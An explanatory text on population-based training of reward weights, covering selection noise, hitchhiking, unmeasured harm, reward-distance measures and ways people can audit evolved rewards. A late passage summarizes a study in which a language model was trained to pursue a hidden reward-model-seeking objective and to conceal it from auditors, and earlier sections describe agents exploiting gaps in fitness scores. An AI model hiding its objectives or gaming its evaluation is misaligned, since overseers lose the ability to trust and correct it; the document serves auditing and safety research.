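MF-PBT divides its agents into groups, and Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025) consider it impractical for small populations. Their *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* proposes a method for eight agents. The method starts with an interval of 1 percent of the training budget. Whenever progress stalls, it restarts the search with the interval doubled, giving half the agents new random networks and the other half a copy of an old network with its weights shrunk and noise added. On eight tasks, a single run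 of the method beat four of five older PBT variants, even though each variant used the best of the four intervals tried for it. The fifth scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant and tuning that variant took four times as much computing.

*To be greedy, or not to be* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) compared five variants of population-based training and found that greedily pursuing short-term gains helped on some tasks and hurt on others. A developer evolving reward weights for a new game can't know beforehand whether greed will help or hurt.

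### Weights that spread with a good network

Because PBT copies a network and its reward weights together, a reward weight can spread just because it was paired with a good network. Geneticists call this hitchhiking. The table below gives made-up win rates that two networks would reach after further training with two different tag weights.

| | Strong network | Weak network |
|---|---|---|
| Tag weight 1 | 60% | 40% |
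| Tag weight 2 | 65% | 45% |

A reward weight of 2 gives a win rate five percentage points higher than a weight of 1 with either network. But suppose the population contains only the strong network with a weight of 1 and the weak network with a weight of 2. The strong network wins 60 percent of its matches and the weak one 45 percent, so PBT replaces the weak network and its weight with copies of the strong network's, and the better weight disappears from the population.

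The final population has some value for every reward weight, even one with no effect, and that value can also spread. If 30 agents are equally good, a new mutation in one of them has a 1 in 30 chance of eventually reaching all the others through random copying. Suppose 5 out of 100 mutations are useful, each with a 1 in 5 chance of taking over the population, and the other 95 do nothing. We should then expect one useful mutation and about three useless ones (95/30 = 3.2) to take over, so a mutation that has spread to every agent is about three times as likely to be useless as useful.

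There is good evidence that networks can spread for reasons unrelated to their settings. In the 2017 experiments, Jaderberg and colleagues noticed that agents that got lucky while exploring their environment quickly spread through the population. Doulazmi and colleagues tested this by giving every agent the same default settings for the whole run and letting PBT copy only networks. On HalfCheetah and Walker2D, the population still beat 32 agents training independently. It did worse on both tasks when PBT also tuned the settings. If each agent had carried a reward weight that did nothing, the weight's average value would have shifted during these runs as the successful networks spread, and someone looking at a chart might have thought the shift caused the improvement.

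Borghi, Im and Pareschi (2026), in *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, give a mathematical account of the problem. The fitness F(θ, h) that PBT measures depends on both the network θ and its settings h. What one would like to compare is the "effective fitness" of the settings alone,

F̄(h) = E[ F(θ, h) ], with θ drawn from μ(θ | h),

where μ(θ | h) is the distribution of networks that training with h would eventually produce. Borghi and colleagues prove that if networks settle into this distribution quickly compared with the pace of selection, the search behaves as though it were comparing F̄. If there is also a single best setting and selection is strong enough, the population's average setting moves towards it. These conditions seem unlikely to hold in Capture the Flag, where a network can play 1,000 games under a mutated reward table after hundreds of thousands under earlier ones.

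A search can weaken the link between networks and reward weights by not always copying them together. The football players had only a 50 percent chance of copying each setting. When Iterated PBT restarts, it gives random networks to half the population and random settings to half, drawing the two halves independently. Both approaches test reward weights with different networks, but they also break up combinations that worked well. Training every new weight with several networks would measure its effect more clearly, but testing a single mutation on five networks, each with an unchanged copy for comparison, would take ten agents.

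### Lucky results

Match results are noisy, so the weaker of two agents may be ahead when PBT compares them. Suppose agent A has a 52 percent chance of winning each match against agent B, and B wins the rest. The binomial distribution gives the chance of each possible score after a given number of matches.

| Games played | B is ahead | Level | A is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 34% | 17% | 48% |
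| 200 | 26% | 5% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1% | 89% |

It takes about 1,700 games to bring the chance that B is ahead below 5 percent. Elo ratings improve on this by combining results against many opponents, but the agents keep learning as they play, so a rating based on thousands of games gets part of its precision from games played by earlier versions of the agent.

Besides giving the policy time to respond to a mutation, waiting periods allow more results to come in. The cost is again fewer mutations.

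A copying threshold lets one agent replace another only if it wins by a set margin, such as at least 14 of 20 games between them. This threshold lowers the chance that B replaces A from 34 to 4 percent, but it also lowers the chance that A replaces B from 48 to 8 percent, so usually neither is replaced. It does little harm when agents differ greatly in strength, since an agent with an 80 percent chance of winning each game passes it 91 percent of the time. A threshold therefore works well for removing failures but seldom settles the choice between reward weights whose results differ by a few points, which is probably the more common case late in training.

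Wrongly replacing an agent that has a 52 percent win rate with one that has a 48 percent win rate loses little skill. The greater loss is in diversity, because the replaced agent's reward weights may exist nowhere else. If 30 agents were equally good and every copy were random, all of them would descend from a single founder after an average of 841 copies, or about 28 for each place in the population. A Capture the Flag run can include up to 13,500 mutation steps, so chance alone could easily produce a population with a single founder, and shared ancestry doesn't prove that the founder's rewards were better.

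The noise also inflates the winner's score, because that score is the maximum of many noisy evaluations, as Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026) note in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*. If 30 agents each have a true win rate of 50 percent and each play 200 games, the leader will appear to win about 57 percent. To avoid this, Nisioti and colleagues report the score of a network whose parameters are the average of the whole population's. A simpler solution is to choose the winner first and then measure its win rate in new games, though these extra games serve only for measurement.

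### Opponents from the same population

Even a perfectly measured win rate depends on the opponents. An agent might win 70 percent of its games against attackers and 30 percent against defenders. In a population of 20 attackers and 10 defenders, it would win about 57 percent overall, so other agents would copy its reward table. With 10 attackers and 20 defenders, the same agent would win about 43 percent and be replaced. An agent's success can also lower its later win rate, because as its copies replace attackers, fewer of the opponents it usually beats remain.

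The football teams that beat one another in a circle are a more complicated example. Nash averaging can correct for an excess of similar opponents, but it cannot measure how an agent would do against a style of play that no agent in the population uses.

One remedy is to include outside opponents in the fitness measure. For Capture the Flag, Jaderberg and colleagues ran evaluation tournaments that included scripted bots, people and copies of agents saved earlier in training. They used the bots and people only for evaluation, and the ratings for selection came from training matches. Saved agents would be the easiest to add, and they would reveal an agent that had learned to beat its current rivals while forgetting how to beat older ones. But results against weak old agents do little to identify the strongest current agent, and an agent could gain fitness by exploiting the habits of a fixed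 opponent, such as a scripted bot.

### Scores kept out of the search

Developers can detect this kind of overfitting by keeping a second score that plays no part in selection, as in the 2017 translation experiments. PBT selected models by their BLEU score on one set of sentences, where it raised the score from 23.71 for the hand-tuned model to 24.23, a gain of 0.52 points. On a separate test set, the score rose from 22.30 to 22.65, a gain of 0.35 points, or about two thirds as much.

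When Jaderberg and colleagues trained networks to generate images, they selected networks by one version of the Inception score, which rates images with a classifier, and reported a version that uses a different classifier. They used two versions because they worried that selecting by the reported score would overfit the models to it. The score used for selection rose by 0.41 and the reported score by 0.44, so the gain carried over completely in this case.

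In a game, the second score could come from maps and opponents that never appear in training. Measuring it requires extra matches. It stays independent only as long as nobody uses it to choose among runs, for example by repeating the search ten times and keeping the run with the best held-out score.

### Harm that fitness does not measure

A held-out score of the same kind cannot reveal harm that it does not measure. If fitness counts only wins, a reward weight that makes a robot strain its joints gets the same fitness as one that doesn't, provided both win equally often. If straining the joints saves time, selection will favour it. The robot-hand policies described earlier, whose fitness counted successes but not smoothness, carry this risk.

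Evolutionary searches have exploited such gaps for decades. When Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures in 1994 and selected those that moved fastest over land, a creature could score well simply by being tall and falling over. Sims fixed this by letting each creature collapse before the measurement began. His search changed bodies and control systems instead of reward weights, but selection by a faulty score works the same way for both. As in this case, people usually discover the gap by watching what the search has produced, and then close it.

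If both loops share a gap, as with the faulty Enigmata checker, changing the reward weights cannot help. Adding a second fitness measure, such as damage, closes a gap that people have already thought of. If the search adds the two measures together, someone has to decide how many wins a broken joint is worth, which is another hand-set weight. Arkadiy Dushatskiy and colleagues published a multi-objective version of PBT in 2023. Multi-objective methods usually avoid a fixed weight by checking whether one candidate dominates another, meaning that it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one.

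With more measures, fewer comparisons have a winner. If scores on different measures are unrelated and there are no ties, the chance that one of two agents beats the other on every measure is 1/2 with two measures, 1/4 with three and 1/16 with five. Selection then weakens, and people have to make the final choice among agents that are good in different ways. A simpler rule is to disqualify any agent above a fixed damage limit and rank the rest by wins. This keeps selection strong, but agents have no incentive to reduce damage further once they are below the limit.

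### Rewards fitted to one learner

Serena Booth and colleagues studied hand-designed rewards in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), using the task in which an agent must drink before it can eat. Their computational experiments confirmed that people can overfit a reward function to a learning algorithm and its hyperparameters, so that the reward function loses its advantage when these change. They also watched reinforcement-learning experts design rewards for the task by trial and error, and found overfitting there too.

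The experts also tended to make a different mistake, judging each situation by itself even though a learning agent maximises its total reward over time. For example, an agent that gets 1 for having eaten and 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty can collect the 0.5 at almost every step by staying near the water, even though the two values may look sensible side by side. PBT is partly protected against this mistake because it evaluates rewards by how trained agents behave. It has no such protection against overfitting, because every agent in the population normally uses the same algorithm, and the search tunes the reward weights and the other settings to suit each other.

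PBT changes the reward weights during training, so the final set may not suit an agent that is just starting to learn. The 2017 DeepMind Lab test of fixed final settings supports this only indirectly, because those settings did not include reward weights. Replaying the whole schedule should work better but could also fail, because the original changes were timed to one network's progress and a new network may learn more slowly. For example, if a replay of the Capture the Flag schedule lowers the pick-up reward after 50,000 games, a slower agent may not yet have learned to bring a flag home. To avoid this, the schedule would have to follow the agent's progress instead of the number of games.

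The direct remedy is to score each set of weights by training new agents with it, preferably with more than one algorithm. In the grid worlds of Zheng and colleagues, a reward network developed over many agents' lifetimes still worked with a learning algorithm that had not been used to develop it. But testing 30 reward tables with three algorithms and five random seeds would take 450 full training runs, compared with 30 for a population of the same size. A developer who only wants one strong player has little reason to do this. The tests matter more if people intend to reuse the weights or cite them as a finding about the game.

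### Bounds and fixed penalties

People can also restrict the changes the search may make. In the version of PBT that Borghi and colleagues analyse, a mutation that would take a setting outside its permitted range moves it to the nearest allowed value. This takes little computation and prevents extreme weights, but a separate limit on each weight may not rule out a bad combination.

In the earlier example of the chaser and the attacker, a developer would have to limit the ratio of the tag weight to the capture weight. Capping only the tag weight at 1.3, just below the critical value of 4/3, would not be enough, because two downward mutations of the capture weight would still make chasing earn more. Setting a limit on the ratio requires knowing roughly where behaviour changes for the worse, which depends on how well the agents play. A limit that is too strict may also exclude weights that beginners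 need. If many agents end up exactly at a limit, selection was probably pushing in that direction, and the developer should find out why before relaxing it.

Another option is to add a penalty that the search cannot mutate, but its influence still depends on the other weights. Suppose a robot gains 10 points for a delivery and loses 1 for each collision. A route with one delivery and 12 collisions scores −2, which is worse than staying still. If the search raises the delivery reward to 20, the same route scores 8. The fixed penalty for fast movement in the robot-hand experiments has the same weakness. Keeping the sum of the evolved weights constant would limit the effect, though the search could still shift weight from other rewards to deliveries.

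If the search can change the discount factor, it can also reduce the penalty's influence by raising that factor. If the collisions happen now and the delivery comes 100 steps later, a delivery reward of 10 is worth 3.7 now with a discount factor of 0.99 and 9.0 with 0.999. This increase more than doubles the value of the delivery relative to the collisions without changing either weight. To prevent this, a developer would have to fix the discount factor too and lose any benefit a longer horizon might have brought.

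A fixed collision penalty also affects only the inner loop. If careful robots deliver less often and fitness counts only deliveries, selection will keep favouring agents that have learned to collide despite the penalty. Counting collisions in the fitness measure as well would remove that advantage. If no collision is acceptable, the control system can block movements that might cause one. This works whatever the reward weights are, but it also prevents some fast movements that would have been safe.

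## How people can audit evolved rewards

An agent's final reward table is only a small part of the evidence about its training. Earlier reward weights also shaped the network, and weights that disappeared from the population may have been as good as those that survived. An auditor therefore starts with the records of the run, then examines the reward weights, trains new agents and tests the finished agent. Researchers have tried only some of these steps on rewards evolved with PBT, and the others come from work on hand-set rewards, learned rewards and language models.

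### Records of the run

PBT already needs a shared store of scores and saved networks. Jaderberg and colleagues noted in 2017 that an ordinary file system is enough. The developer mainly has to stop deleting old entries to turn this store into an audit record.

For every copy and mutation, the record should include:

- the agent, the parent it copied and the number of games played so far;
- all reward weights and other settings, before and after the change;
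- the fitness of both agents, the number of matches behind it and the opponents in those matches;
- the version of the code.

Comparisons that led to no copy should be in the record too, because they show how close the losing weights came.

A Capture the Flag run has at most 13,500 mutation steps, so recording 30 numbers at each step would take only about 3 megabytes. Saving a network at every step would take much more space, 540 gigabytes if the network had 10 million parameters of 4 bytes each.

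With these records, an auditor can follow one lineage instead of relying on population averages, which can mislead. Suppose half the agents start with a tag weight of 1 and half with 2, and the second half replaces the first. The average rises from 1.5 to 2, even though the weight stayed at 2 in every surviving lineage.

The 2017 paper traces the learning rates and dropout rates of individual lineages for image generation and translation. For reward weights, Liu and colleagues plot the values of individual football agents over time, and the Capture the Flag preprint plots three of the thirteen weights. No published study appears to give the complete reward history of one evolved agent.

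A family tree can also help an auditor find mutations worth testing. In the tree for the Atari agents, Jaderberg and colleagues noticed that some mutations late in training were followed by a sharp drop in score compared with the parent, whereas in the tree for image generation, almost every member improved on its parent. The researchers suggest the drops may reflect the general instability of reinforcement learning, so a drop after a mutation does not prove that the mutation caused it.

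Even complete records may not allow an exact replay. In Capture the Flag, 1,920 processes played matches at the same time, and each network update used the 32 stretches of play that had arrived most recently. The order of arrival depended on the computers' timing, so a rerun with the same random seeds would produce a different network. An auditor can therefore replay the schedule of reward weights but not the exact run. The 2017 paper describes a partly synchronised version of PBT, in which each member trains for a fixed number of steps before the comparisons begin. This would make the order of events easier to reproduce, but fast members would have to wait for slow ones.

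### Reading the weights

Two tables of reward weights can look different only because they use different scales. An auditor can remove this difference by dividing the weights in each table by that table's weight for capturing the flag, for example, or by the sum of its weights' absolute values. The auditor should also record the original scale because it can affect learning.

The next step is to multiply each weight by the number of times its event occurs in a game. A weight of 0.2 on an event that happens 40 times adds 8 to the agent's total reward, which is more than the 6 added by a weight of 6 on an event that happens once.

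The total can still be a poor guide to what the agent learns. Suppose the frequent event happens 40 times per game with one style of play and 38 times with another, while the rare event happens once per game with the first style and once every two games with the second. The first style earns 0.4 more from the frequent event and 3 more from the rare one. The rare event therefore influences the choice of style much more, although it contributes less to the total.

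Event counts also change as the agent learns. A beginner might see the frequent event 40 times a game but the rare one only once in 50 games. The events would then contribute 8 and 0.12 per game, so the beginner would get very little practice at whatever leads to the rare event. An auditor who has saved networks from several stages can count the events at each stage and multiply the counts by the reward weights used at the time.

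A table with thirteen weights of equal size is a useful reference point for Capture the Flag. Three entries add up to the captures by the agent's team minus those by the opponents. Three more do the same for flag pickups, and another three for flag returns. The last four add up to the number of tags the agent makes minus the number of times an opponent tags it.

Readers can see what a change in one weight does by adding up the rewards for different match results. Suppose the penalty for a capture by the opponents doubles to 2, while the reward for a capture by either teammate stays at 1. Counting only captures, a 1–0 win earns 1, a 0–0 draw earns 0 and a 3–2 win earns −1, so the agent would get more reward for the draw than for the 3–2 win. The penalty for opponents' captures did double during DeepMind's run, but the published chart leaves out the weights for the team's own captures, so readers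 cannot do this calculation for the real agents.

### Sanity checks

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Brad Knox and colleagues listed eight sanity checks for a reward function and found flaws in nearly all the published driving rewards they examined. The checks cover, for example, whether the reward ranks outcomes as people would, how much risk it permits, whether it leaves out something important and whether an agent could exploit a loophole.

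The check for risk looks for the point at which the reward makes two choices equally good. Suppose a car earns 100 for completing a trip, loses 1,000 for a crash and gets 0 for staying parked. If it crashes with probability p, a trip earns on average

100(1 − p) − 1,000p = 100 − 1,100p.

This is positive for any p below 1/11, so the reward favours driving even if one trip in twelve ends in a crash. If a search raises the reward for a completed trip to 200, the limit rises to one trip in six. Someone who hasn't done this calculation may think the crash penalty of 1,000 is severe. The same kind of calculation applies to the earlier example of flag raids, which were worth attempting only if more than a third succeeded.

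An auditor can check how an evolved reward table ranks matches in a game by adding up the reward that each recorded match would earn under it. If many lost matches earn more than many won ones, the table rewards something other than winning. This check requires no new training, and the auditor can repeat it for every table in a lineage. The recorded matches should include unusual play, because a population that never tries a bad strategy produces no record of how much reward that strategy would earn.

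A weight can fail a check without being harmful. For example, a large reward for picking up the flag may rank matches badly but still help an agent early in training learn to carry flags home. The same weight is more worrying late in training, when the agent no longer needs the help. Nobody appears to have published these checks for a PBT-evolved reward.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

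An auditor can't reliably tell whether two searches found the same reward by subtracting one set of numbers from the other. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that two rewards can be far apart numerically and still rank all policies the same way, or be very close and rank them in opposite orders. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 produces the first case, and comparing a tiny reward with its negative produces the second.

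Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It compares two rewards without training an agent on either. The calculation has three steps:

1. Choose a set of states, actions and transitions on which to compare the rewards.
2. Convert each reward to a standard form that removes any potential-based shaping.
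3. Correlate the two standard forms across the chosen transitions.

The standard form of a reward R is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ].

Here s, a and s′ are the state, action and next state of one transition. S, A and S′ are random draws from the chosen states and actions, and E is an average over them. The formula adds the discounted average reward for leaving s′ and subtracts the average reward for leaving s. If shaping lowers every reward for leaving s by the same amount, the average falls by that amount too, so subtracting the average cancels the change. The last term removes any constant added to all rewards.

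If ρ is the correlation between the two standard forms, the distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 when the standard forms rise and fall together exactly, and 1 when they are exact opposites. Doubling a reward doesn't change the distance, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

A made-up world with two rooms, A and B, shows the calculation. The discount factor is 0.5 and all four moves count equally. The "shaped" reward is the first reward plus a shaping term whose potential is 0 in A and 2 in B.

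| Move | Reward for ending in B | Shaped version | Reward for changing rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B to A | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| B to B | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first two columns have different values but the same standard form, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, so their distance is 0. The last column's standard form is −0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, so its correlation with the first two is 0 and its distance from them is 0.71. This reflects a real difference, since the first two rewards favour staying in B and the last favours walking back and forth.

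### What EPIC guarantees

Suppose an agent follows the best policy for reward B, but someone judges it by reward A. Its regret is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy for A. Gleave and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions,

regret ≤ 16 K ‖R_A‖₂ D / (1 − γ).

‖R_A‖₂ measures the size of the rewards. K must be large enough that neither best policy ever makes a transition more than K times as likely as it is in the chosen data. If the data leave out a transition that occurs under one of these policies, no finite K is large enough and the guarantee no longer holds.

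The bound is loose for long games. If K and ‖R_A‖₂ are both 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and every reward lies between −1 and 1, the bound is 1,600 times the distance. Regret cannot exceed 200 under these assumptions, so the bound is informative only for distances below 0.125. Sampling all transitions evenly guarantees a finite K, but K could be as large as 50,000 in a world of 100 states and 5 actions.

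Gleave and colleagues also tested the distance in a simulated maze. They used several methods to learn rewards from data, measured each reward's distance from the true reward, and trained new agents on it. They also built a deliberately misleading reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the real goal. In the table, the return is the agents' average score under the true reward, and values closer to zero are better.

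| Reward | Distance, random play | Distance, expert play | Distance, mixture of both | Return of new agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations, using states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations, using states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
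| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

For the four learned rewards, a small distance went with a good return on all the data the researchers used. The distances also predicted performance in a second maze with the wall in a different place. Mirage looked almost perfect on data from random or expert play, since neither often reached the remote spot. Mixing the two revealed the problem because the expert part got around the wall and the random part then wandered off the direct route.

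An evolved reward function could give agents high reward for a routine that doesn't help them win. If no agent in the population has found that routine, an auditor won't see the flaw in matches between those agents. The auditor should therefore add matches played by early agents, by agents that act at random, and by people who are deliberately looking for such routines.

### STARC and the rules of the environment

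STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances between rewards. Like EPIC, it removes shaping and scale, but it also accounts for how likely each outcome is. Suppose an attempted tag succeeds half the time. One reward gives 2 for a success and 0 for a miss, while another gives 1 either way. Both average 1 per attempt, so they rank all policies in the same order. STARC treats them as the same reward, but EPIC's standard form does not remove the difference.

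One way to calculate a STARC distance starts by choosing any policy π. Its value function V, computed separately for each reward, gives the expected discounted reward from each state onwards. The standard form is then

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[ R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) ],

where S′ is a random next state that follows from taking action a in state s. The subtraction and addition of values remove the shaping, and the average removes differences that depend only on which outcome happened to follow. The next step divides c(R) by its overall size. The last step measures an ordinary distance between the two resulting sets of numbers. If c(R) is zero everywhere, the calculation leaves it as it is.

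Skalse and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance between two rewards limits how much an agent can lose in the worst case by improving its policy under one reward when people care about the other. They also prove that a large distance means some such loss is possible. Their guarantee covers all pairs of policies, while EPIC's covers only the best policy for each reward, so theirs suits agents that are still well short of the best policy after training. They also show that EPIC provides neither an upper nor a lower bound on regret as they define it. Their theorems assume finitely many states and actions, though people can calculate STARC distances in continuous environments too.

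A STARC distance gives a stronger guarantee, but it applies to only one environment. If opponents become easier to tag and attempts succeed 80 percent of the time, the first reward in the example gives 1.6 per attempt and the second still gives 1, so they are no longer equivalent. Gleave and colleagues deliberately designed EPIC to ignore how the environment works so that the result could apply to new environments. They note that no distance of that kind can also provide a lower bound on regret in every environment. If actions have no effect, for example, all policies do equally well, however different the rewards are.

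### Applying distances to evolved rewards

These methods were made to compare learned rewards with a known one, and no published study appears to have used them on rewards evolved with PBT. EPIC is hard to apply to event tables because it draws s and s′ independently. It can pair a Capture the Flag score of 0–0 with a score of 3–1 one step later, a jump for which the reward table has no entry. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) describes a similar problem, that learned rewards can give inaccurate values for transitions unlike those in their training data, and proposes a distance that uses the environment's own transitions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) deals with the case where the available data cover few of the possible transitions.

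A simpler method is to calculate each recorded match's total reward under two reward tables and correlate the totals. Gleave and colleagues used this as a baseline for EPIC and found that it can fail when rewards include shaping and matches start from different states. This is less of a concern with two event tables, because they differ in the rewards they give for events, not by a shaping potential.

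A small distance between two reward tables does not guarantee similar match results, whichever measure an auditor uses. In the invented example of the chaser and the attacker, a capture was worth 6, and raising the value of a tag from 1 to 1.44 made chasing earn more reward than attacking, which is enough to turn attackers that win into chasers that lose. Yet if tags and captures vary independently from match to match, with standard deviations of 3 and 1, the totals under the two tables have a correlation of 0.987, for a distance of only 0.08.

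Comparing the tables with each other also cannot show which one is right. When the true reward is unknown, Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping learned rewards by distance, since a reward is more likely to be correct if several methods produce similar ones. For PBT, the grouped tables would have to come from separate runs, because tables from one population usually share an ancestor.

### Training new agents

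An auditor cannot tell from the records and distances whether a weight caused a behaviour. To test that, the auditor has to change the weight and train again. A lineage's network comes from one continuous sequence of training, even though it moved between places in the population. The auditor can therefore reproduce that sequence with a single new agent, without any copying, if there are saved opponents from each stage to play against.

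| Test | If the new agents do as well | If they do worse |
|---|---|---|
| Use the final weights from the start | The final table is enough to train a good agent | Earlier weights mattered, or the final ones suit only a trained network |
| Replay the whole schedule with new random seeds | The benefits of the schedule carry over | The original agent was lucky, or the timing suited only its network |
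| Replay the schedule with one weight held at its starting value | The changes in that weight were unnecessary, or another weight made up for them | The changes in that weight helped |

Auditors should compare groups of new agents with each other. The original agent may be the best of 30, and some of its lead is probably luck, so most replays will fall short of it even if the schedule is good. For the last test, they should compare the results with replays of the unchanged schedule. An auditor could also replay the schedule of a lineage that died out. If its replays do as well, selection among the reward weights contributed little.

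An auditor who resets one weight at a time can also miss an effect that either of two weights can produce alone. If a high reward for either picking up the flag or capturing it is enough to teach agents to raid, they will still learn to raid when the auditor resets only one of those weights. The auditor has to reset both to see the effect.

The closest published test on a PBT schedule is a 2017 DeepMind Lab experiment that fixed the final settings, but those settings were not reward weights. In maze experiments by Gleave and colleagues, the two rewards learned from demonstrations had each been trained together with a policy, and those policies did well, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. New agents trained from scratch on the finished rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7. The researchers suggest that the rewards were reasonable for the situations the original policies encountered but not for those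 an untrained agent encounters. PBT also develops rewards and policies together, so an auditor should be prepared for a successful agent's final reward weights to fail with a new agent.

The test suggested earlier for home defence in Capture the Flag, holding the penalty for opponents' captures at its early value, would take a lot of training. Each new agent would need about 450,000 games, one thirtieth of the training in the original population. Comparing five agents that have the weight fixed with five on the normal schedule would take ten such runs. Testing all thirteen weights separately, with the same five normal agents for comparison, would take 70 runs, more than twice the training in the original population.

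Five agents per group may still be too few. If win rates typically vary by 5 percentage points between seeds, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 3 points, so the test would often miss an effect smaller than 6 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point effect at the usual 5 percent significance level, the test would need about 44 agents in each group, or 88 runs for one weight. Another test uses less compute by starting from a saved network just before an important mutation and continuing training with and without it. Each continuation of 50,000 games takes a ninth of the compute of a full run, but this test doesn't measure the effects of earlier weights.

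The Capture the Flag network receives its reward as an input, so changing a weight affects both the reward it learns from and the information it gets during play. To separate these effects, the auditor can use the changed reward for learning while feeding the old reward to the network, and then do the reverse. Agents that don't receive the reward as an input, such as those in Doom, don't need this extra test.

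### Testing the finished agent

Auditors can run some tests with only the trained network. The simulated football agents had a separate value estimate for each reward. These estimates show which future rewards an agent expects, though an expected reward may not affect its next action. The Capture the Flag agents had one combined estimate. Jaderberg and colleagues measured which pixels affected it and found that it responded to flags, other players and the information displayed on the screen. Which objects affected the estimate often depended on the situation.

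The researchers also used simple classifiers to look for information inside the network. These could tell whether both flags were away from their bases with a score of 91 percent, where guessing would score 50. For a self-play agent, the score was 70 percent. Individual neurons came to represent some facts. One was active only when the agent's teammate was carrying the flag. This information was spread across the network after 45,000 games and did not become concentrated in that neuron until around 200,000.

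These results show what information about the match is available to the agent, which helps in designing further tests, but they don't identify the agent's goal. An agent whose goal is to capture flags and one whose goal is to tag opponents would both have reason to track the flag carrier. An auditor could switch a neuron that carries this information on or off and see whether the agent's play changes. This would show whether the policy uses the information, but not which goal it serves.

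A better way to test an agent's goal is to put it in situations where a rewarded event and winning don't coincide. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, is the main model for this test. Its best-known agent, mentioned earlier, learned to run to the end of a level because the coin was always there. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin. Moving the coin in even a small share of the training levels made this much less common.

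In another of their games, which is closer to the problem of evolved weights, an agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. During training, keys were scarcer than chests, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agent went on collecting keys it could not use, even though the reward had been correct all along. A PBT agent may also get a direct reward for an intermediate step like collecting a key, which gives it another reason to learn the wrong goal.

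In Capture the Flag, an auditor could leave the opponents' flag undefended and put a motionless opponent in a remote room, where tagging it gives no advantage. The auditor would turn off learning, run the same map with and without this opponent, and compare the number of captures. If an agent captures five flags without the opponent but only one with it, the opportunity to tag has drawn the agent away from the flag. If it captures five in both cases, it can recognise that the tag is useless, at least in this situation.

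Running the map without the opponent helps distinguish a lack of skill from a wrong goal, because an agent that cannot find the flag would do badly in both versions. Testing several agents trained under different tag weights is more informative. If those with larger weights are drawn away from the flag more often, the evolved reward is a likely cause. The fetch test removed opponents, but capturing flags was still both the rewarded event and the way to score, so the results did not show which of the two the agents were pursuing.

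Even a large set of such tests covers only the conflicts someone thought to create. People also can't be sure of an agent's training reward from its behaviour, because many rewards can lead to the same play. In the invented example, every tag weight below 4/3 favours the attacker. Watching attackers win could show that the weight was probably below 4/3, but not its exact value.

### Searching for an unknown objective

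In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a language model's hidden objective. They trained the model to seek high scores from reward models, which rate outputs automatically during training, even when this conflicted with what users wanted. They also trained it not to reveal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what it had learned.

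Three of the four teams had the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the planted objective. They searched the data, studied the model's internal activity and tried to provoke behaviour that would reveal the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find it. The test covered one model with a deliberately planted objective, so it doesn't establish a general success rate, but it is a strong argument for giving auditors the training records.

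Anthropic later built language-model agents to automate the same investigation. In its 2025 report on these agents, a single agent found the objective in about 13 percent of attempts. Combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42 percent. Automatic audits may therefore help produce leads, but a failure to find anything is weak evidence that nothing is there.

Someone auditing an agent trained with population-based training (PBT) can read its reward table, and the agent has no reason to conceal anything. The auditor still doesn't know which of several goals that fit those rewards, if any, the policy learned. Game agents can't answer questions, and much of their training data is gameplay that the auditor would have to interpret.

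A blind test of how well people can audit PBT-evolved rewards would be useful, but none appears to exist. One team could train agents with several secret reward tables, some with a deliberately excessive weight, and ask another team to identify the faulty agents. All the auditors would get the finished agents, but only some would also get the full lineage, so the researchers could measure how much the records help.

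### Approval and documentation

Auditors may find that the search did what its designers asked and still doubt that the designers asked for the right thing. Someone has to approve the fitness measure, the list of events and the bounds before training begins. The people responsible for how the agent will be used should approve the fitness measure, because it determines which kinds of success and harm count. People who know the task are better able to notice events missing from the list. If the agent could cause damage, someone who does not benefit from a higher score should approve the bounds.

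Approving these choices in advance also prevents a team from changing the fitness measure until its favourite agent wins. Changes may still be necessary, as when the robot-hand task became harder during training, but the team should record the reason, the date and the agents affected. It could also agree on conditions that pause the search, such as a weight that reaches its limit or a ratio at which the reward starts to favour collisions.

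*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Thomas Krendl Gilbert and colleagues, proposes that designers maintain a document describing what they want a system to optimise, how they chose and tested the reward, and how they will respond to changes after deployment. For an evolved reward, the report could state the approved fitness measure and bounds, and link to the complete lineage.

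The European Union's AI Act almost requires part of this. For high-risk systems, Annex IV requires technical documentation of the main design choices, including what the system is "designed to optimise for" and the relevance of its parameters. Annex XI has similar wording for general-purpose models. An evolved reward seems relevant to both, but the Act has no separate rule for rewards set by a search and does not explicitly require a record of every copy and mutation. A developer might satisfy the wording by describing only the fitness measure and the final weights, which would not be enough for the retraining tests described above.

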